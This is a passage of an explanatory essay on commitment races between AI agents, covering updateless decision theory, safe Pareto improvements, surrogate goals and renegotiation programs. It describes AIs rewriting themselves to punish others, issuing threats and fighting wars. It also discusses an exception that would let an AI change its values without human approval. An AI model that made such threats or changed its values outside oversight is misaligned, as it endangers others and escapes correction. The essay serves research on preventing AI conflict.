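In Kokotajlo's main example, the agents only want to defend themselves. Two AIs think about game theory and commitment races, and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the threshold. Many years later they meet, learn about each other's commitments, and end up in all-out war.

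In the computing example without an outside option, the two solutions differ by only 16.7 units, but A and B would lose all 100, plus any damage from the punishments. Each would have done better by accepting the other's idea of fairness.

Parfit told a smaller story of the same kind in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share an island, and one of them has made himself always carry out his threats. He enslaves the other by threatening her with a bomb. She escapes by making herself always ignore threats, and he can see that she has changed. But one day he forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. She ignores the threat, he carries it out, and both die.

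One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they have to commit before they have had time to become that wise. They would all gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner than the others. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that a person can't simply decide to be vengeful for life, whereas an AI may be able to do so by editing its code, and can then prove that it has. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against.

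He isn't certain that this is a big problem, and he doesn't say that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome. The argument is plausible for agents that fit his narrow definition. How worried we should be depends on how closely real AI systems would fit that definition, particularly early on.

### Ignorance of the other side

Unlike parties behind a veil of ignorance, agents in a commitment race know their own positions, but each avoids learning about the other's commitments. Each can therefore demand what suits it, but doesn't know enough to avoid a clash with the other's demands.

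Each agent has an incentive not to read the other's code. As before, a program that always demands 95 units gains when its opponent reads it and gives way. If A knows that B will choose without reading A's code, A cannot gain this way and has more reason to demand less. Refusing to read A's code therefore protects B, just as being unreachable by mail would. But A can also refuse to read B's code, and then nothing ensures that their demands are compatible.

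Program equilibrium doesn't remove this problem, because the players still choose their programs without seeing each other's. If one program demands 80 and the other insists on 50, reading the code afterwards can't make them compatible.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post thought that refusing to look might solve the problem. A driver in Chicken can win by throwing out the steering wheel, but only if the other driver sees it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself rather like committing to act on your prior beliefs. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each believes the other will probably swerve.

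### Chicken between two updateless agents

Updateless agents judge a policy by their prior, so they are in much the same situation as the blindfolded drivers. Suppose two of them play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, and neither lets its choice depend on the other's. Each assigns a prior probability *p* to the other daring. Daring is then worth −10*p* on average. Swerving is worth −1 if the other dares and −0.5 otherwise, which averages −0.5 − 0.5*p*.

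| Chance that the other dares | Expected payoff from daring | Expected payoff from swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.10 | −0.505 |
| 3% | −0.30 | −0.515 |
| 5.3% (1/19) | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 10% | −1.00 | −0.55 |

If each agent puts the chance that the other will dare at 3%, both dare and get −10 each. If one puts it at 3% and the other at 10%, the first dares, the second swerves, and they avoid a crash. If both put it at 10%, both swerve and get −0.5 each. So they crash only when each is confident enough that the other will swerve.

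Updateless agents may collide even if they read each other's code at the last moment. An ordinary agent that read "dare" in the other's code would swerve, and lose 1 instead of 10. An updateless agent instead judges the policy of swerving in such cases by its expected payoff under its prior. Suppose it thinks that 3% of drivers dare regardless and that the other 97% read its code and choose their best response. If it swerves whenever the other dares, they all dare, and it gets −1 every time. If it always dares, the 97% swerve and it loses 10 only against the 3%, so its expected payoff is −0.3. It therefore chooses always to dare, even after reading that it has met one of the 3%.

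The two agents' priors about each other are wrong, since both dare. If each had known that the other reasoned in the same way, neither would have believed the 3% figure, but each was avoiding that kind of knowledge. Abram Demski has described such a meeting as a race "to make the most uninformed decision".

Martín Soto is unsure whether competition would eliminate agents like this. An agent that always dares gains a lot when others give way but suffers badly when they don't. One that responds to others avoids crashes, but may lose most of its resources to agents that exploit it.

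### Can updateless agents take their time?

Yudkowsky rejects the second step of Kokotajlo's argument. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. The agents he proposes would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make those demands unprofitable, however early the other side had committed. Kokotajlo mostly agrees. An agent that resists threats in this way isn't a consequentialist in his sense, and he thinks agents worthy of being called rational will probably cope with commitment races. He worries that the AIs we build might not be like this, or might make foolish commitments early in their development.

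Wei Dai was less optimistic. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer in one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky then agreed there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have.

Soto argued that your opponent can use Yudkowsky's method against you. Suppose you think $10 should be split equally, and you enforce this by sometimes refusing anything worse. Your opponent thinks it should get $7. It can write a program that recognizes your policy and accepts an equal split slightly less than three fifths of the time. Proposing an equal split then gets you less than $3 on average, so you would do better to offer $7. Which policy works again depends on who responds to whom. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents not to play in a way that rewards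 this kind of maneuver. Soto accepts that they could avoid it, but doesn't see why most of them would, since the choice depends on their early beliefs.

A different argument is that an updateless agent never has to hurry to commit. When it faces a threat, it can do what it would have wanted to commit to before the threat, using everything it has learned about bargaining in the meantime. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says this would prevent merely careless commitments. But it doesn't help with the crash in Chicken, where each agent deliberately keeps its choice independent of the other's. The approach also requires an agent to make its updatelessness credible to others, which may be hard if most agents update most of the time.

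Kokotajlo also questions what "would have wanted" means. The agent has to imagine its earlier self with its present intelligence but without knowing that the threat was coming. Some of that intelligence consists of experience with threats, so it isn't obvious what the agent should leave out.

Still, bullying may not work for long. Kokotajlo points out that a bully does well only if it mostly meets consequentialists. If enough agents have some defense against exploitation, whether evolved, learned or designed, threats lead to damaging fights. He notes that most people would pay a ransom for a relative, but kidnapping remains fairly rare because governments suppress it. Dai replied that exploitation could be much worse among AIs, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, whereas an AI could demand that its victims build another AI that serves it and hand everything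 over.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may have the wrong probabilities and may also have failed to think of something important. Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness to deal with this.

Their example is a version of Chicken between Alice, who is updateless, and a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it knows in advance how Alice will respond to each move. If she will dare whatever happens, a normal predictor swerves, and she gets 0. If she would swerve after seeing it dare, it dares, and she gets −1. So Alice resolves always to dare. She hasn't imagined that the predictor might be reckless and dare no matter what she would do.

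Then Alice sees the predictor dare, and this possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and dares. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability *c* she should have given to a reckless predictor at the start, and follows the policy that is best under that revised prior. Always daring is worth 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a reckless one, so it is worth −10*c* overall. Swerving after the predictor dares is worth −1 against either. Alice should therefore swerve if *c* is above 1/10.

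For example, if Alice thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she thinks she should have given a reckless predictor only a 5% chance, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares even though she can see that the predictor hasn't swerved. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would swerve in both cases. Open-mindedness lets Alice correct her prior for possibilities she had failed to imagine, but she still doesn't update on the predictor's move.

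A normal predictor can exploit this. If it knows that *c* will come out above 1/10, it can dare on purpose to make Alice think of reckless predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had kept her original prior. To be safe from this trick, she would have to go on daring, but if *c* is above 1/10, daring isn't the best policy on her revised prior. So no policy in this game is both optimal ex ante and safe from exploitation.

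Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal policy. If *c* is 20%, say, swerving leaves Alice 1 worse off in the 80% of cases where the predictor is normal and 9 better off in the 20% where it is reckless, so she gains 1 on average. This seems right as long as her revised prior is reasonable. But they leave open how she should choose that prior, and an opponent that could influence it would have a lot of power over her.

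Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues for open-mindedness using a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. Every week, Omega asks the agent for $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. A standard updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world that never existed, and Demski expects many readers to feel that at some point this becomes foolish.

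Open-mindedness could prevent the war between Kokotajlo's two AIs if the first AI had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. On learning of it, the first AI might decide that it should have allowed for agents that considered this solution fair. Open-mindedness wouldn't help if both AIs had known about both solutions and each had stood firm because it expected the other to yield. Macé and colleagues also mention that an agent may want to close its mind on purpose. A fixed policy can be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment, so the race could push agents away from open-mindedness.

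### Commitments with a waiting period

Another approach is to let agents commit early but give them time to change their minds. A proposal called the Boomerang protocol requires all commitments to go through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that agrees on when each was published. In terms of Chicken, a steering wheel that a driver throws out comes back once, and the driver can catch it. The main rules are:

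- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period.
- Before the period ends, its author submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel it, and opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so authors have a reason to keep it secret.
- A later commitment can depend on what happens to an earlier one, but not normally the other way around.

Suppose the waiting period is a minute, and two drivers commit to daring one second apart, before either knows about the other's commitment. Without the protocol, they would crash and get −10 each, but the waiting period lets both find out who was first while they can still change their minds. The second driver can submit "cancel mine if the first driver keeps theirs". If the first driver keeps the commitment, the second swerves, so the first gets 0 and the second gets −1. A further rule lets the first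 driver make its decision depend on a better deal the second proposes during the waiting period.

The second driver can still dare and hope that the first gives way. But that seems less likely than before, because both know who is expected to give way and the second has a safe alternative. The protocol's main drawback is that it doesn't make the outcome fair. It replaces many races with a single race to publish first, so an agent with a faster connection can win the larger share.

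Getting agents to use the system is also hard, since an agent that could commit credibly elsewhere would have a reason to do so. The proposal treats adoption as its hardest problem. Agents might also cheat by announcing a decision publicly and paying a trusted go-between to submit it, so that nobody else had the information needed to cancel it. The protocol can't help agents that fixed their policies before they had a shared system, like the two AIs that met after many years.

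Agents without a shared system could commit to a procedure instead of a demand. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that an agent promise to agree on a common model of the world with any future bargaining partner and then apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's. The agent could keep learning facts after committing, but it would still have to decide in advance which solutions to accept. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be reasonable but wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because other commitments that had looked good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

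### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents would not be short of time. An agent must commit before it simulates the other side and sees the other side's commitment, and before its own thinking becomes so elaborate that others lack the compute to simulate it. Neither deadline is close, so the agent can think for as long as it likes without looking at the other side's commitment. It can then choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with what others will choose.

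Within days, the author had two doubts about the solution. The first was that an agent might be unable to think carefully about bargaining without accidentally imagining its opponent in enough detail to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Soto is less optimistic, because an agent learns something about what others will do even by thinking about the basic incentives of a game. To choose a demand compatible with B's, A needs a good idea of how B thinks, and a good enough idea is hard to distinguish from a simulation.

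The second doubt was more serious. Suppose an agent has resolved not to yield to anyone who makes an immovable demand. It could add an exception for opponents that made themselves immovable before they could have known about the exception. The exception would save the agent from some pointless fights, and it couldn't encourage anyone to become immovable, because it covers only agents that didn't know about it. But if sensible agents add this exception, an agent that makes an extreme demand without thinking about how others will respond gets what it wants, so committing in ignorance is rewarded again.

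As a possible solution, the author suggested that even a simple agent might be able to predict part of how a more complex one decides, in which case the complex agent's policy of refusing could deter the simple one after all. This would help only against opponents that make the prediction, and an agent that commits without looking may not.

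## Limiting the damage when demands clash

Two agents may make incompatible demands because they disagree about what is fair or because they committed too early. If they can't prevent this, they might at least be able to limit the damage.

Agents may find it hard to agree even on a way to limit the damage. Drivers in Chicken could avoid a crash by agreeing to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 0 without the agreement, so turns it down. If both drivers are this confident, they are heading for a crash, but no agreement gives both as much as they expect without one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver may also pretend to be confident to get better terms.

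### Improving every outcome at once

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose addressing this with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties therefore don't have to predict how the bargaining would have gone without the change.

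In the main example, the Demand Game, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other side. Each commission will also raise an army, since a country with an army can invade one that has none. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The countries could give their commissions new instructions, on condition that the other country does the same. The commissions must not raise an army, and they must treat a clash of demands as though it were as bad as the war. In reality, a clash between two unarmed countries does little harm. The table shows what the countries really get, with Aliceland's payoff first:

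| | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. This argument assumes that a commission never picks an option when another is better whatever the other side does. It also assumes that the commissions play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible as long as the commissions care about the numbers in their instructions, perhaps because their pay depends on them.

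If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries can see that the new instructions are better without knowing how often the commissions will make demands.

People have to choose an agreement from behind the veil of ignorance before they learn their positions, because it may look bad to them afterwards. A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off ex post, so agents that know their positions have no such reason to reject it. They also don't need a shared idea of fairness, because each can go on demanding whatever it thinks right. For the same reason, the improvement doesn't make the division fairer, and if Aliceland would have got the desert under the original instructions, it still gets it under the new ones.

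### Surrogate goals

The idea grew out of earlier work on threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, says in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* that Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and that Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent already cares about.

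Suppose B threatens to destroy A's weather records unless A hands over 10 units of computing time. Destroying them would be bad for B and far worse for A. A could make itself care whether B displays a certain meaningless number on a screen, and give in to a threat to display it exactly as often as it would to the threat against its records. Displaying a number takes B almost no effort, so B would rather make that threat. If A refuses, B displays the number and the records survive.

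Only A has to change anything, but it has to give in to the new threat at the right rate. If A gives in too rarely, B will go back to threatening the records. If A gives in too often, B has a reason to make more threats. The right rate is hard to find because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. B also has to believe that A's new goal is real, which is easier if B can read A's code.

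### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, get a similar result without changing anyone's goals. A renegotiation program consists of an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and instructions for what to do if the defaults clash. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over territory might instead hold a lottery in which each state's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

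The states may disagree about those chances and insist on different lotteries, in which case they have a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement. To reduce it, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a whole set of outcomes:

1. Each program checks that the other is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the first program just runs its default.
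2. Each program works out what would happen if both ran their defaults.
3. Each program produces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides. This set can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
4. If the two sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both. If the sets don't overlap, the default result stands.

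Suppose A demands 66.7 of 100 units of computing time, B demands 50, and a clash leaves both with nothing. For simplicity, suppose also that the only divisions on offer are 66.7/33.3, 50/50 and those in between, though the agents can leave some units unused. A's program accepts any outcome that gives B exactly 33.3 and A at least 50. B's program accepts any outcome that gives A exactly 50 and B at least 33.3. The only outcome both programs accept gives A 50 and B 33.3, and leaves 16.7 units unused. Each agent gets what it would have got by accepting the other's demand.

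Armstrong suggested the same compromise in 2013, as described earlier. DiGiovanni and colleagues add an argument that each agent has reason to adopt such a policy even if the two have not agreed on it first.

In general, the method guarantees each agent the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. This floor depends on which agreements are possible, not on what the agents happen to demand:

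| | Floor for each side | Result of a clash without renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions from 50/50 to 66.7/33.3 | 50, 33.3 | 0, 0 |
| Any division | 50, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Any division, and B can use all 100 units | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the second row, B's floor is 0 because 100/0 is an efficient division. In the third row, the floor is no better than a clash, so the guarantee doesn't help. The guarantee helps most when conflict is much worse than giving in, as in Chicken and most wars.

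### Why the floor holds and why it is no higher

The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, read each other's code perfectly and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that if they add to the overlap outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one the shared rule would have picked, the rule's new choice makes neither worse off. Finally, it assumes that an agent accepts more outcomes when it loses nothing by doing so.

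The remaining assumptions are about what each agent believes. Each agent expects a program that never renegotiates to treat a renegotiation program the same way as the renegotiation program's default. It also expects that if it accepts more outcomes of the kind in the example, the other program will at most respond by accepting some of them too.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program A might use, and the result it would get against some program of B's. Suppose this result leaves someone below their floor.
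2. A now also accepts outcomes that are at least as good for both as this result, give both at least their floors, and raise B's payoff no further than B's floor.
3. If B's program accepts none of these, nothing changes.
4. If B's program accepts some of them, A does at least as well as before. If the two had already agreed on something, this follows from the assumption about the shared rule. If they had clashed, the new result is one of the outcomes A added, all of which are at least as good for A.
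5. So A loses nothing by accepting these outcomes, and the same goes for B. If both accept them, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least its floor.

A's set has to depend on B's program. Suppose B's program would have settled for an outcome worth 60 to A and 20 to B. If A always accepted 50 for itself and 33.3 for B, the shared rule might pick that instead, and A would get 10 less. So against this program, A adds only outcomes that give it at least 60.

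DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that these assumptions don't guarantee anything better than the floor, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and have to improve the result for both each time. Suppose A expects B to offer it nearly 66.7 by the last round if A makes tiny concessions along the way. A's best plan is then to make only tiny concessions. If B expects the same of A, they might end up with 50.1 and 33.4. The assumptions allow both agents to be this badly wrong about each other.

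The assumption about how the other program will respond is the most doubtful one. A 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements from the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Lukas Finnveden with spotting a flaw. A's program offers the floor to any renegotiation program, so B has little to lose by bargaining harder in the renegotiation itself. For example, B could stop accepting 60/40 and hold out for 50/50, knowing that it would get 33.3 anyway. A could probably prevent this by offering the floor only to programs that don't respond in this way, but according to the agenda, this still needs a formal check. A summary of the result, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, originally described the assumptions about beliefs as mild, but was changed in July 2026 to describe them as "arguably strong".

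### Demanding more because a clash costs less

People with fire insurance may be less careful with matches, and an agent with a guaranteed floor may be less careful about its demands. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to demand 50 units or 33.3. A can expect:

| | Without renegotiation | With a floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A demands 66.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 |

The floor therefore leads A to raise its demand from 50 to 66.7. If B demands 50, B gets 33.3 instead of 50, so it would have been better off without the option to renegotiate. B may refuse to take part unless it is sure that taking part won't raise A's demand.

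The center's agenda gives two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, A's demand is the same as it would have been if B hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, A's demand is the same as it would have been if A had known, before choosing it, that B wouldn't take part.

A can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose A submits a program that demands 66.7 whether or not B's program renegotiates. B can't lower this demand by refusing to renegotiate, and if B is going to demand 50, refusing would leave it with nothing instead of 33.3, so B has reason to renegotiate. But A chose 66.7 only because it expected B to renegotiate, and would otherwise have chosen 50. B can check participation independence by reading A's program, but foreknowledge independence depends on how A came to choose that program, which may be much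 harder to find out.

In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, participation independence and their assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each agent willing to take part. The agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is also needed. One clear advantage of foreknowledge independence is that an agent that satisfies it makes no higher demands of agents that refuse to renegotiate. In the example, A's higher demand causes a real clash if B refuses to renegotiate.

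Foreknowledge independence would also make it more important to adopt surrogate goals early. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats to it, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. An agent that fixes its demands before handing over to a successor with a surrogate goal lacks this reason, because the threats will be aimed at something the first agent never cared about.

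Oesterheld has raised a related problem, which the agenda calls the justification gap. In the Demand Game, the new instructions are better than the original ones however the commissions play. But this doesn't show that they are better than Aliceland's other options, such as ordering its commission to demand the desert no matter what. One response, taken by DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to look for improvements that work with any starting strategy. Oesterheld suggests separating the decisions, so that an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments.

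### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require others to inspect an agent's goals or code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe Pareto improvements that need only promises about behavior. Others can tell afterwards whether everyone kept these promises, so courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce them.

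The simplest such promise is to give up an option. In one example, Alice is a lawyer negotiating a contract with Bob, who isn't. Bob expects her to hide loopholes in the fine print, so he insists on a simple contract that is less useful to both of them. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob will accept a more detailed contract. They still have to bargain over the terms, but in the example, every combination of demands is now worth 1 more to each of them.

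Another method is to play a token game, whose moves have no effect except through promises. Two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Instead of acting at once, they write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination:

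| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first chooses "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The lotteries can improve on the original payoffs because they include actions that neither country would normally take, such as claiming the other's part of the seaway as well as its own. If both choose "navy", they toss a coin to decide between a real naval conflict and two peaceful announcements.

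Every payoff in the token game is 40% closer to 5 than in the original. The relative sizes of the gains and losses haven't changed, so neither country has a reason to become more aggressive, but the countries also can't remove the conflict altogether. The commissions in the Demand Game treat a harmless clash as a war because they are instructed to, whereas the countries in the token game play for themselves and know how much they will really lose in a clash.

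Token games don't help in plain Chicken. When one driver dares and the other swerves, the outcome is already efficient, so the payoffs of 0 and −1 can't change. If the other payoffs have to stay in proportion to these, the crash payoff must stay at −10.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the original game might have ended inefficiently, provided the agents can credibly reveal how they would have played it. Readable code is one way to reveal this.

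*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* adds other ways to improve token games. The players can promise to destroy some of their own money, to pay each other, or to trade with an outsider. In randomly generated games, these additions produce improvements considerably more often than earlier methods do, especially when the players can pay each other.

In Chicken, only the outsider helps. For example, the drivers could promise that if both choose "dare" in the token game, both will actually swerve and each will pay the outsider money worth 9.5 units of payoff to them. Together with the −0.5 from swerving, this is as bad for them as a crash, so they have no reason to play differently. But the outsider now has a chance of receiving a large payment and will pay the drivers something in advance for it, which they keep whatever happens.

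### Will capable agents do this anyway?

Samin thinks smart agents won't need these measures, because occasional refusals will deter unfair demands. DiGiovanni replies that the other side may already have committed to a high demand because it expected a different policy.

The two approaches can also work together. When A demands 66.7, occasional refusals leave B with only about 25 units on average. With a floor of 50 for A and 33.3 for B, B could refuse every time and still get 33.3. A would get 50, no more than if it had agreed with B. B could therefore keep to its position without losing anything, but so could A, and the floor gives neither of them a reason to change its mind about what is fair.

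The center agrees that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. In its agenda, the center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, and expects this to add very little risk. That may be optimistic, since an AI could wrongly conclude that the exception applied.

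The center also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests will check whether models understand these improvements, reason about them correctly, and suggest them when they would clearly help. The tests will start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

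The agenda gives one preliminary example of such a test but no failure rates. It reports only an informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. According to the agenda, clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and results from current models may not apply to later ones. Attempts to fix the failures could also backfire, because a model that learns to delay commitments in general might delay the ones that make safe Pareto improvements possible.
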